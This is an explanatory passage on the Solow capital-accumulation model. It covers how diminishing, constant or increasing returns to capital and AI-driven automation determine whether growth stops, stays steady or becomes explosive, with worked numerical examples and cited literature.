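# When Capital Accumulation Leads to Explosive Growth: The Solow Model With and Without Increasing Returns

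## The capital-accumulation model and the words used to describe growth

The Solow model is the standard simple account of how an economy grows by accumulating capital. Capital means produced goods used to make more output, such as machines, buildings and computers, and output is everything the economy produces in a year. People consume most of the output and save the rest. Their savings pay for new capital, which increases output, and they save part of the increase too. Economists mostly teach the model to explain why this loop cannot keep raising living standards forever unless technology improves. That conclusion depends on the assumption that each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. Without this assumption, growth can continue at a steady rate or speed up until the equations give infinite output at a finite date.

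With K for the stock of capital and Y for output, the loop fits into one equation:

dK/dt = sY − δK

The left side is the rate at which the capital stock changes per year. On the right, s is the saving rate, the share of output that people turn into new capital, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of existing capital that wears out each year. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives this as the standard equation for reinvestment.

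Dividing both sides of the capital-accumulation equation by K gives capital's percentage growth rate, s(Y/K) − δ. Since s and δ are constants, this rate can change only if Y/K, the output per unit of capital, changes. Most of what follows depends on how that ratio changes as capital accumulates.

### What Solow set out to explain

The American economist Robert Solow published the model in 1956 in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. He was arguing against a theory in which even steady growth was close to impossible, rather than addressing a worry about explosive growth.

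Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 asked when an economy can grow at a constant rate, and found that the saving rate must equal the growth rate of the labour force multiplied by the capital-output ratio (the amount of capital needed to produce a unit of output a year). If that ratio is 4 and the labour force grows 2 percent a year, people must save exactly 8 percent of output. If they save 6 percent, capital grows only 1.5 percent a year and the shortage of jobs worsens every year. If they save 10 percent, there are soon more machines than people to run them. Harrod and Domar treated all three quantities as fixed constants, so the condition could be met only by luck. Economists call a result that holds only at one exact value of a parameter a knife-edge. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled thinking that a visitor from Mars who had read this literature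 would have expected to find capitalism in ruins.

Solow traced the problem with the Harrod–Domar model to its assumption of fixed proportions, under which every machine needs a set number of workers and firms cannot substitute one for the other. His model allows this substitution, so capital per worker can rise or fall until capital and labour grow at the same rate. With the production function he used as his main example, this happens at any saving rate.

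The rest of the older framework he kept:

- The economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or install as capital.
- People save a constant share of output.
- The labour force grows at a constant rate n, which the model takes as given, and everyone has work.
- Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Solow pointed out that this amounts to assuming there is no scarce land.

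Technology is constant in the basic model. Solow added technological progress only as an extension, using a factor that multiplies output and rises over time.

Solow's accumulation equation also differs slightly from the one above. He measured output net of depreciation, so he wrote dK/dt = sY, with no δ. In his version, new workers hold back capital per worker because they need equipment too. With r for capital per worker, F(r,1) for output per worker and n for the growth rate of the labour force, he got dr/dt = sF(r,1) − nr. This has the same form as sY − δK, with n in place of δ. Fixing the number of workers and including depreciation explicitly therefore simplifies the model without changing its logic.

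Solow began by saying that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true," and that the ones to worry about are those on which the conclusions sensitively depend. He was referring to the assumption of fixed proportions. In his own model, the conclusions depend sensitively on the assumption about how output responds to more capital.

### The capital exponent

Solow's main example was the Cobb–Douglas production function, Y = K^α L^(1−α), where L is labour. With the number of workers and the level of technology both fixed, one can choose units in which they equal 1 and drop out, which leaves

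Y = K^α

The capital exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1 percent. Returns to capital are diminishing if α is below 1, constant if it equals 1 and increasing if it is above 1. Doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2^α, so output rises 26 percent if α is one third, doubles if α is 1 and rises about 130 percent if α is 1.2. The growth rate depends on the ratio Y/K, which equals K^(α−1). As capital accumulates, this ratio falls under diminishing returns, stays constant under constant returns and rises under increasing returns.

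Textbook reasoning puts the exponent on capital at roughly one third for rich economies. In a competitive economy with a Cobb–Douglas production function, this exponent equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2020) estimate that this share has historically been about a third throughout the developed world.

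Solow assumed that α is below 1. His formula makes no sense when α is above 1, because labour's exponent, 1 − α, would be negative and hiring more people would reduce output. A model with increasing returns to capital must therefore drop another of his assumptions, most naturally the assumption that doubling capital and labour exactly doubles output.

### Returns to capital and returns to scale

That rule concerns returns to scale, which are easy to confuse with returns to capital. Suppose a workshop has ten people at ten sewing machines, and the owner buys ten more machines but hires nobody. Output rises a bit, because a broken machine no longer stops anyone's work and each person can keep two machines threaded for different jobs. But as Davidson says of the general case, once everyone's hands are full, another machine adds very little, so the returns to capital are diminishing. If the owner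 instead opens a second workshop with ten more machines and ten more people, it makes as much as the first. Output doubles, so the returns to scale are constant. With the same technology and an α of one third, doubling the machines alone raises output by 26 percent, while doubling both machines and people raises it by 100 percent.

Growth economists call an input accumulable if its stock grows faster when output is higher. Capital is accumulable in practically every growth model, because saving out of income pays for new machines. Labour was once accumulable too, when more food meant more surviving children, but Davidson dates the end of that link in the developed countries to about 1880, after which people had fewer children as they grew richer. The strength of the feedback between output and accumulable inputs depends on the returns to all those inputs taken together, or on the returns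 to capital alone if capital is the only one.

If output could be used to increase every input, the two notions would coincide. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the phrase "increasing returns to scale" for such an economy. It assumes that AI systems can stand in for workers, so investment can enlarge the labour force as well as the stock of machines. The phrase would be misleading for an economy with a fixed number of workers.

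### Exponential, superexponential, explosive

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time, about 35 years at 2 percent a year. In superexponential growth the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth in the world economy appears to have been superexponential up to about 1900. In the data Davidson cites, growth in gross world product (the output of all countries together) first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. He warns that the ancient figures are highly uncertain.

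Explosive growth, in the mathematical sense, is superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. This happens when doubling times shrink fast enough. If the first doubling takes eight years, the second four, the third two, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years.

A quantity's growth rate can rise forever without the quantity becoming infinite in finite time. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a quantity whose growth rate equals the logarithm of its current level. The rate rises without limit, and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. But its doubling times shrink only roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series with an infinite sum, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek call growth a "Type I growth explosion" if its rate rises without bound and a "Type II" if output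 becomes infinite in finite time.

Ord shows that in models where the speed of growth is a power of the current level, as it is with Y = K^α if one ignores depreciation, any superexponential growth also reaches infinity at a finite date. He also stresses that economists use powers because they are convenient, which is a reason to be careful about applying the result to real economies.

Nobody in this literature seems to expect actual infinities. Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics rules them out, but that growth could resemble such a curve for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. A famous example shows why the date at which a curve reaches infinity shouldn't be read literally. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a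 Distribution* (2026) opens with this episode.

### Growth above 30 percent a year

Much of the writing on AI instead calls growth "explosive" when it passes a threshold. Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, in which output must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick rebound after a disaster does not count. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Matt Clancy in Asterisk, Besiroglu defined it as growth at a multiple of the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade.

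Growth can be explosive in the mathematical sense or the threshold sense without being explosive in both. An economy that grew at a constant 35 percent a year would pass Davidson's 30 percent threshold every year, but its growth would only be exponential. An economy on a path to infinity can spend thousands of years growing at less than 1 percent a year. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, returns to scale are constant and technology stands still, but the growth rate settles above 30 percent a year if AI workers are cheap enough to build. A forecast of growth above 30 percent a year therefore need not involve increasing returns. It is safest to reserve "explosive" on its own for the mathematical sense and to state the figure when discussing the threshold.

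The threshold comes from attempts to forecast AI. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, was estimating when "transformative AI" might arrive, and she defined it by its effect on the economy rather than by what the software would look like. Interviewed by Daniel Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Davidson renders her definition as growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, and reports that she put the chance of such AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Because the definition is economic, economists can check the forecast. If growth theory gave strong reasons to expect about 3 percent a year until 2100, then AI of this kind could not arrive this century. Davidson made this check using an argument about feedback loops and found no such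 reasons. Economists have since moved towards defining the term by the mechanism. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a shorter version of their survey, reserve it for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

### A running example

Suppose the saving rate is s = 0.24, the depreciation rate is δ = 0.06, and the economy starts with capital of 1. Output also starts at 1, whatever α is, because 1 raised to any power is 1. People put 0.24 into new capital and 0.06 of the old capital wears out, so capital initially grows by 0.18, or 18 percent a year, whether returns are diminishing, constant or increasing.

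The saving and depreciation rates are ordinary, but this economy starts with capital worth only one year of output, while real economies have capital worth several years of output. That is why it initially grows so much faster than any rich country.

After the first instant, capital is no longer 1 and the exponent begins to matter. The growth rate of capital at any later moment is

0.24 K^(α−1) − 0.06

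and α is the only number in it still to be chosen.

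## Diminishing returns to capital: growth that stops

If α is below 1, the example economy's 18 percent growth starts to slow at once and eventually all but disappears. With Y = K^α, the accumulation equation becomes

dK/dt = sK^α − δK

where sK^α is investment and δK is depreciation. The same share of the capital stock wears out every year, so twice as much capital means twice as much depreciation. Investment is a constant share of output, and output rises more slowly than capital. With α = 1/3, twice as much capital means only 26 percent more investment. Investment in the example starts out four times as large as depreciation, but depreciation catches up:

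| Year | Capital | Output | Investment | Depreciation | Growth rate of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 18% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 6.1% |
| 20 | 4.32 | 1.63 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 6.81 | 1.90 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 7.84 | 1.99 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.1% |

Growth stops where investment equals depreciation, sK^α = δK. Dividing both sides by δK^α gives K^(1−α) = s/δ, so the capital stock at that point is

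K* = (s/δ)^(1/(1−α))

This is the steady state. In the example, s/δ is 4 and the exponent is 3/2, so K* = 8 and output is 2. People still save 24 percent of their income, but the 0.48 they invest exactly replaces the capital that wears out.

### Why the economy returns to the steady state

An economy with too much capital shrinks back to the same point. If this one started with 27 units, output would be 3 and people would invest 0.72, but 1.62 would wear out. Zero capital is also a steady state, because an economy without capital produces nothing to invest. But it is unstable. Solow noted that the slightest windfall of capital would set the economy growing towards the other steady state.

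Wars provide a rough test of this because they destroy capital on a huge scale. In the lecture notes *The Solow Model*, Whelan (2014) points to Germany and Japan, which grew very strongly after the Second World War and recovered their prosperity despite the bombing. He also cites a study by Edward Miguel and Gerard Roland of Vietnam, where American bombing hit some regions far harder than others. They found little evidence that the most heavily bombed regions still showed damage relative to the rest in 2002. Because they compared regions with each other, their result does not show how much the bombing harmed Vietnam as a whole. People and money can also move between regions of a country, which the model leaves out.

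Whelan writes that the economy converges in this way under any production function with diminishing returns. That is slightly too general, and Solow's 1956 paper contains a counterexample. With the number of workers fixed at 1, it is

Y = (a√K + 1)² = a²K + 2a√K + 1

where a is a constant. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, but never less than a². If a is 0.6, output per unit of capital falls towards 0.36 and no further. With the saving and depreciation rates of the example, capital growth then slows towards 0.24 × 0.36 − 0.06, or about 2.6 percent a year, and never stops. For growth to stop, Y/K has to fall all the way to δ/s. When Y = K^α and α is a constant below 1, Y/K heads towards zero, so it always gets there. In Solow's counterexample, the percentage by which output responds to a 1 percent rise in capital is below 1 at every level of capital, but it creeps up towards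 1 as capital accumulates.

### How long it takes

The equation for K is awkward to solve directly because K appears in it both as itself and as a power. A substitution gets rid of the power. Mukoyama (2020), in *An Analytical Solution for the Solow Model*, works through it using a textbook method. Define

k = K^(1−α)

The percentage growth rate of k is 1 − α times that of K, which is sK^(α−1) − δ. Since K^(α−1) is 1/k, this makes the growth rate of k equal to (1−α)(s/k − δ). Multiplying by k gives

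dk/dt = (1−α)(s − δk)

This equation is linear. Its steady state is k* = s/δ, and its solution is

k(t) = k* + (k₀ − k*) e^(−(1−α)δt)

where k₀ is the starting value. The gap between k and its steady state therefore closes at the rate (1−α)δ. In the example that is 2/3 × 0.06, or 4 percent a year, which halves the gap about every 17 years. k starts at 1 and heads for 4. It reaches 2.5 after 17 years and 3.25 after 35. As Mukoyama points out, the economy gets closer and closer to the steady state but never quite arrives.

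The variable k is the capital-output ratio, since Y = K^α makes K^(1−α) equal to K/Y. Harrod and Domar had treated that ratio as fixed, but here it adjusts until saving is just enough to maintain it. McQuinn and Whelan, in *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross Country Growth Dynamics*, stress that this ratio is what converges in Solow's model. The model does not predict whether poor countries catch up with rich ones without an added assumption about their technology.

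The speed formula includes α but not the saving rate, and α matters a lot. If α were 2/3, the steady state would be 64 units of capital instead of 8, and the gap in k would take 35 years to halve. If α were 0.9, the steady state would be over a million units and the gap would take 116 years to halve. Capital in that economy would still be growing at 4 percent a year after a century, compared with less than 0.1 percent if α were 1/3. Someone with only the first few decades of data might well conclude that returns to capital were constant.

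### What more saving achieves

Under the Harrod–Domar theory, an economy that has stopped growing because investment only just covers depreciation can grow again by investing more. In his 1987 Nobel lecture, Solow recalled that the theory's recipe for doubling the growth rate of an economy with surplus labour was to double its saving rate. He remembered that writers on economic development often described a sustained rise in saving as the key to faster growth. He had found the recipe implausible, though he could no longer remember exactly why.

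Suppose the example economy is in its steady state and people double their saving rate from 24 to 48 percent. Capital growth jumps from zero to 6 percent a year and output growth to 2 percent. But depreciation again starts catching up with investment, and the gap between k and its new steady state halves every 17 years, as before. Capital ends up at 22.6, output ends up 41 percent higher at 2.83, and growth returns to zero. In general, steady-state output is (s/δ)^(α/(1−α)). With α = 1/3 the exponent is one half, so doubling the saving rate multiplies output by the square root of 2. For a more ordinary increase in the saving rate, from 20 to 25 percent of output, Whelan calculates a long-run output gain of 11.8 percent.

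Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which would change the growth rate permanently. Telling them apart can take a long time. In the example, output is still growing at about 0.6 percent a year two decades after saving increases. Lebre de Freitas (2024), in *Economic Growth Models*, quotes Sachs and Warner's warning that a level effect can look like a growth effect for long periods because real economies may take decades to adjust.

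People could keep output growing for a while by repeatedly raising the saving rate, but the rate cannot exceed 100 percent. At that rate, output in the example would settle at about 4.1, roughly double the original steady state, with nothing left to consume. People would be worse off well before then. Steady-state consumption is 1.52 units a year at a saving rate of 24 percent but only 1.47 at 48 percent, because the larger capital stock needs so much replacement.

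The Soviet Union is the best-known case of a country that tried to grow this way. Whelan quotes Paul Krugman's 1994 article *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, which describes how Soviet planners put an ever-growing share of industrial output into building new factories. Western economists found that growth in inputs explained essentially all of the growth in output. Efficiency was improving much more slowly than in the West and, by some estimates, hardly at all, so they predicted a slowdown long before it became obvious. The case supports the model, but it isn't a clean test of diminishing returns to capital, because Soviet planners also moved millions of farm workers into cities and millions of women into paid work, which a country can do only once.

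### A growing population

Population growth keeps total output growing, but it doesn't make anyone richer. To see why, put the workers back into the production function, Y = K^α L^(1−α), and let their number grow at the rate n. With r for capital per worker, as in Solow's paper, the equation is

dr/dt = sr^α − (δ + n)r

New workers dilute capital per worker just as depreciation does, so the steady state is the same as before with δ + n in place of δ:

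r* = (s/(δ + n))^(1/(1−α))

If the workforce in the example grows 1 percent a year, capital per worker settles at 6.3 and output per worker at 1.85. Total capital and total output then grow at 1 percent a year for as long as the workforce does, but output per worker stays constant. It is lower than the 2 units it would be with a constant workforce because part of saving goes to equipping new workers.

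### Capital that never wears out

So far depreciation looks like the culprit, since growth stops when replacing old machines uses up all the investment. But growth fades even if machines last forever. With δ = 0 and a constant number of workers, the equation for k becomes

dk/dt = (1−α)s

In the example, capital after t years is now (1 + 0.16t)^(3/2) and output is (1 + 0.16t)^(1/2), so both grow without limit. But the growth rate of capital is 0.24/(1 + 0.16t), which falls from 24 percent at the start to 2.7 percent after 50 years, 1.4 percent after a century and 0.15 percent after a millennium. Output takes about 19 years to double the first time, 75 years the second time and 300 years the third. Depreciation determines whether output has a ceiling, but diminishing returns push the growth rate to zero either way.

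Solow's original equation, which has no δ, shares this property. He noted that with a constant saving rate the capital stock in his model could never stop growing, which ruled out the stationary state that the classical economists David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill described. To allow for one, he suggested letting people save less as the return on capital falls. If they stop saving at some low return, and capital becomes abundant enough to push the return down that far, accumulation can stop even though capital never wears out.

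Growth that slows forever without stopping lies between exponential growth and stagnation. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) argue in *When economic growth is less than exponential* that economists too often treat it as stagnation. They study paths on which the growth rate shrinks at a percentage rate proportional to its current level, and they call the factor of proportionality the damping coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, a growth rate of 4 percent would shrink by about 2 percent of itself in a year, to about 3.92 percent. A coefficient of 0 gives exponential growth, and a coefficient of 1 gives growth by the same absolute amount each year. For capital in the zero-depreciation economy, the coefficient is 1 − α, or 2/3 in the example, so the stock gains more units each year even as its percentage growth falls. For output the coefficient is 2, so the yearly gain in units also shrinks.

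Groth and his co-authors also fitted such paths to the post-war output per person of a sample of rich countries. The paths fitted very well, with coefficients from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. They did not claim that this describes the data better than the usual account, in which these countries were slowing down towards steady exponential growth. Technology was also improving over the period, so the good fit is not evidence that capital accumulation alone can produce such a path.

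### Why the model needs technological progress from outside

More saving, more people and longer-lasting machines all fail to keep output per person growing at a steady rate. In the standard model only better technology can do that. Suppose technology multiplies output by a factor that rises at the rate g. Output per worker then grows at g directly, and the additional output pays for additional capital, which raises output further. In the long run capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker, and contributes α times that growth rate. The growth rate of output per worker therefore equals g plus α times itself, which works out as

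g/(1−α)

With α = 1/3 and technology improving 2 percent a year, output per worker grows 3 percent a year. If g is zero, so is long-run growth. (Solow's 1956 paper has output growing more slowly than capital in this case, which is a slip. If people always invest the same share of output and capital grows at a constant rate, output must grow at that rate too.)

Technology also makes the economy approach its long-run path faster. With 2 percent technological progress, 1 percent population growth and the example's depreciation rate, Whelan calculates that the economy closes about 7 percent of the gap each year, halving it in roughly ten years. He also warns that the common way of splitting growth into its sources understates technology's role. It would credit two percentage points of the 3 percent to technology and one to capital accumulation, but capital per worker would not grow without technological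 progress, so all three points ultimately come from technology.

The model does not explain where g comes from. *2025 Nobel Prize in Economics* (2025), a commentary from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, recalls critics' complaint that Solow had treated productivity growth as "manna from heaven". Much of the post-war know-how in fact came from heavy public spending, for example on mass-producing penicillin and on early computers. But economists could not simply add a research sector to the model. If doubling capital and labour exactly doubles output, and competitive firms pay each input what an additional unit of it produces, those payments use up all the output and leave nothing to pay inventors.

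## Constant returns to capital: steady growth, and what full automation does

When α equals 1, an extra machine adds as much to output as the one before it, and growth no longer fades. Output is proportional to capital:

Y = BK

B is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year, and for now it stays constant. Growth economists usually write this constant as A, so they call this the AK model. The accumulation equation becomes dK/dt = sBK − δK, and dividing by K gives capital's growth rate:

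sB − δ

K has dropped out, so a large economy grows exactly as fast as a small one. Starting from K₀, capital follows K(t) = K₀e^((sB−δ)t).

With B = 1, the running example keeps its initial 18 percent growth forever, and capital doubles about every four years. With B = 0.5, it grows 6 percent a year. With B = 0.25, people invest 0.06 for every unit of capital, which only replaces what wears out, so the economy doesn't grow. With a lower B, it shrinks. Growth under constant returns can therefore last, but it isn't necessarily fast. To grow more than 30 percent a year, this economy would need B above 1.5, which means machines that produce output worth their own cost in under eight months.

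In this model, saving more raises growth permanently. At B = 0.5, doubling the saving rate from 24 to 48 percent raises growth from 6 to 18 percent a year. The economy also never recovers from losing capital, because a smaller capital stock does not grow any faster. If a war destroyed half the capital stock, the economy would stay about twelve years behind its old path. The post-war recoveries of Germany and Japan suggest that real economies did not work this way. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, also judged that the more focused comparisons between countries favoured extended versions of his own model. The case for constant returns therefore rests mostly on what machines might do in future.

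### Machines that can do all the work

Returns to capital diminish because machines run short of people to operate them. That stops being true if machines can do everything people do. In the extreme case of perfect substitution, firms can always swap machines for workers at the same fixed rate, and output is simply the sum of what each produces:

Y = BK + H

H is the output of a fixed number of human workers. In this case, Trammell and Korinek interpret B as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

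Suppose B and H are both 0.5, so that output again starts at 1 and capital starts out growing 18 percent a year. Capital's growth rate is s(B + H/K) − δ, which falls as capital accumulates because the human contribution, H, stays fixed. The rate is 9.5 percent after ten years and 6.2 percent after fifty, but it never drops below 6 percent. People's share of output falls from a half to 22 percent after ten years and to less than 2 percent after fifty. They still produce as much as before, and if firms pay them what they add to output, their wages don't change.

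The capital exponent, α, is no longer constant in this economy. A 1 percent rise in capital raises output by BK/(BK + H) percent, which is the machines' share of output. This share starts at 0.5 and passes 0.98 within fifty years, but it can't exceed 1, so automation alone can raise α to at most 1. Increasing returns would have to come from something else, such as new ideas.

Adding up the two outputs ignores the fact that robots need equipment too. A robot carpenter still needs a saw. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by dividing capital into equipment, E, and robots, R. With technology held fixed, their production function is

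Y = E^α (L + θR)^(1−α)

where α is now the exponent on equipment alone and a unit of capital in the form of robots does the work of θ people. While capital is scarce, its owners put all of it into equipment and people do all the work. More equipment makes an extra pair of hands more valuable, and once K/L exceeds α/((1−α)θ), it pays to build robots. From then on owners can expand equipment and robots together, in whatever proportion works best, and output becomes a linear function of K. The economy has moved from Solow's case to Y = BK + H just by accumulating capital, without any new invention.

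Trammell and Korinek conclude that if it is possible to build machines that can do all work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. They are describing an economy with improving technology. Without such improvement, growth can stop even when robots are profitable. In the running example, let α be 1/3 and θ be 0.1, so that a robot equal to one worker costs ten units of capital. Owners start building robots in about year 26, when capital reaches 5. But B is then only 0.114, below the 0.25 needed for investment to keep exceeding depreciation, so capital settles at 8.4 instead of the 8 it would reach without robots. If the same robot cost one unit of capital, growth would settle at 6.7 percent a year. Growth continues indefinitely only if the robot costs less than about three units.

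Growth can also last if only the production of machines is automated. Hammond and Rodríguez-Clare (1993), in *On Endogenizing Long-Run Growth*, describe a model by Sergio Rebelo in which capital alone produces new capital, while consumer goods still take both capital and labour. Capital can then grow at a constant rate because producing it requires no workers. If consumer goods follow a Cobb–Douglas function with α = 1/3 and capital grows 6 percent a year, consumption grows 2 percent a year without technological progress. Trammell and Korinek point out that labour's share doesn't fall in this case, but they set the case aside as too dependent on the Cobb–Douglas form. If capital could replace labour less easily in producing consumer goods than that form assumes, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back.

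### Good but imperfect substitutes

Perfect substitution between machines and workers is a strong assumption, and lasting growth does not require it. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is 1 for a Cobb–Douglas function and infinite for perfect substitutes. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between capital and labour at 1 or less.

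What matters for growth is the marginal product of capital, the output that one more unit of capital adds. Under a Cobb–Douglas function with α below 1 it heads to zero as capital accumulates. Hammond and Rodríguez-Clare show that growth lasts if the marginal product instead levels off at some floor μ. Output per unit of capital then falls towards μ as well, so capital growth approaches

sμ − δ

once depreciation is included. The floor has to be higher than δ/s, which is 0.25 in the running example.

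Solow's 1956 counterexample, Y = (a√K + √L)² with the workforce written out, is such a case. Its elasticity of substitution is 2 and its floor is a². He found that output per worker grows without limit if sa² is greater than n, the growth rate of the labour force. With a constant workforce and explicit depreciation, the condition becomes sa² > δ, or a > 0.5 in the running example, so the economy with a = 0.6 in the last section never stopped growing. With a = 0.4, the floor is only 0.16 and capital settles at 100 units.

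So it isn't enough for machines to be gross substitutes for workers. They may still replace workers too poorly, or produce too little, to keep growth going. The standard function for varying the elasticity is

Y = [mK^ρ + (1−m)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where m is the weight on capital and the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). For gross substitutes, Hammond and Rodríguez-Clare calculate a floor of m^(1/ρ). Setting m to 1/3 and L to 1 makes output start at 1 and respond to the first bit of extra capital exactly as it did with α = 1/3. The saving and depreciation rates of the running example then give:

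| Elasticity of substitution | Floor under the marginal product | What happens to capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | settles at 8 |
| 2 | 0.11 | settles at 16 |
| 3 | 0.19 | settles at 34 |
| 5 | 0.253 | grows forever, in the end at 0.08% a year |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.33 | grows forever, in the end at 2% a year |

Growth lasts only if the elasticity of substitution exceeds about 4.8, and even perfect substitution yields growth of just 2 percent, because these machines produce so little. If the machines were more productive to begin with, growth could last at a lower elasticity.

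### Machines that keep improving

If machines become more productive every year, the floor on output per unit of capital rises and eventually passes δ/s, however low it started. Any elasticity of substitution above 1 is then enough for sustained growth in the long run, and that growth is faster than exponential.

Return to Y = BK and let B grow at a constant rate g, from a starting value of B₀. Capital's growth rate at time t is sB₀e^(gt) − δ, which keeps rising. Adding up this growth over time gives

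K(t) = K₀ exp[(sB₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1) − δt]

One exponential now sits inside another, hence the name double-exponential growth. In the running example with B₀ = 1, improving machines by 2 percent a year has these effects:

| Year | B | Growth rate of capital | Capital | Capital if B had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 18% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 34% | 540 | 90 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 59% | 45 million | 8,100 |
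| 100 | 7.39 | 171% | 5 × 10³⁰ | 66 million |

No real economy could reach the figure in the last row, but that figure and those for all later years are finite. Apart from the depreciation term and some constants, this is Ord's example of superexponential growth that is not explosive in the mathematical sense. The growth rate still passes 30 percent a year after about two decades. Davidson found that many standard growth models typically predict growth above that rate once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

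Trammell and Korinek give a reason to assume that machines keep improving. They argue that as long as labour is the scarce input, inventors usually profit most from making workers more productive. Once machines can replace workers, improving the machines is more profitable.

People might save less as they grow richer, which would slow the loop. But the interest rate equals the return on capital, which is also rising, so saving earns more. Trammell and Korinek show that if people's willingness to postpone consumption in exchange for interest stays constant, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to prevent superexponential growth. It could fall that fast only if this willingness declined quickly enough as consumption rose.

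### The knife-edge objection

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu to the AK model, in which α equals 1. Relying on that value would be a serious weakness if it were just a convenient assumption, because with constant technology and Y = K^α, growth in the running example eventually stops if α is 0.99 and explodes if it is 1.01.

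Solow made this complaint in 1994 about an earlier generation of models. Robert Lucas, who had built a model of growth through education, had noticed that slightly diminishing returns would rule out permanent growth. Solow added that slightly increasing returns would be just as damaging to the model. With an exponent of 1.05, 20 percent more capital yields a little over 21 percent more output, which economists might not be able to distinguish from constant returns. Yet Solow calculated that, with this exponent, an economy that saves 10 percent of its output and starts with capital worth one year of output would reach infinite output in about 200 years. He wrote that you would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect an exponent of exactly 1. If the data had strongly supported that value, he would have wanted a convincing reason why the exponent had to be 1.

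Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, stated the problem more generally, as what economists call the linearity critique. A model produces lasting exponential growth only if some quantity in it increases by an amount exactly proportional to its current level. Growiec (2010) traces this knife-edge condition to the assumption of exponential growth itself, so every model that can produce such growth has one. In Solow's model, technology grows at a constant rate only if each year's improvement is exactly proportional to the level already reached. The objection therefore gives little reason to prefer Solow's model to the AK model, but it is a good reason to distrust any forecast of perfectly steady growth.

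Some quantities, such as population, do have a reason to grow in proportion to themselves. Twice as many people can have twice as many children, and Growiec, citing Jones, mentions population growth as one place to put the linear equation. Machines that build machines are much like population in this respect. If capital can do all of labour's work, doubling capital doubles every input that matters, so α = 1 follows from Solow's own assumption of constant returns to scale.

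This agrees with the general rule in Johns Hopkins University's *Generic Analysis of Endogenous Growth Models*: without technological progress from outside, perpetual growth requires constant returns to some set of inputs that people can keep accumulating together. Under full automation, that set contains every input. The models Solow criticised had no such justification for constant returns to capital. They also included a separate contribution from labour, so doubling both inputs more than doubled output. For instance, if output equals capital multiplied by some power of the workforce, growth cannot stay at a constant rate while the workforce grows, because each new worker makes all the existing capital more productive. In Y = BK + H, people add their own output without making capital more productive.

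Copying is a reason to expect α to be near 1, but I don't think it can establish the exact value, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

The replication argument works only for inputs that people can copy. Land cannot be copied, and its fixed supply holds α below 1. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources at under 5 percent, which suggests an α of about 0.95 or more in a fully automated economy. But a larger economy might do better than a copy of the smaller one, for example by discovering more ideas, and that would push α up. These two effects need not cancel out.

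The result is more sensitive to the assumption that doubling all inputs exactly doubles output than to the exact degree of substitution. In the example, any elasticity above 4.8 gave lasting growth, and α then approached 1 without being set to that value.

If α is close to 1 but not equal to it, how much the difference matters depends on the time horizon and on whether α is above or below 1. With α = 0.95, growth in the running example would eventually stop, but only as capital approached about a trillion times its starting level. After a century, capital would still be growing 7.5 percent a year, compared with 18 percent if α were exactly 1. For forecasts of the next few decades, assuming constant returns is tolerable if returns are actually slightly diminishing. The assumption is much more dangerous if returns are slightly increasing, because in Solow's calculation output then becomes infinite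 within 200 years.

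## Increasing returns to capital: infinite output at a finite date

With α above 1, output rises faster than capital, so capital's growth rate rises as capital accumulates. Without depreciation, that rate is sK^(α−1), and each doubling of capital multiplies it by 2^(α−1). If α is 2, the growth rate doubles each time, so every doubling of capital takes half as long as the one before. If capital starts out growing 3 percent a year, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years.

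A smaller exponent makes the doubling times shrink more slowly. With α = 1.5 each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and with α = 1.1 it takes 93 percent as long. For any α above 1, the doubling times form a geometric series with a ratio below 1, so their sum is finite and capital doubles infinitely many times by a finite date.

### Finding the date

Without depreciation, the accumulation equation is

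dK/dt = sK^α

The substitution that solved the model under diminishing returns, k = K^(1−α), works here too, and k is still the capital-output ratio. It turns the equation into

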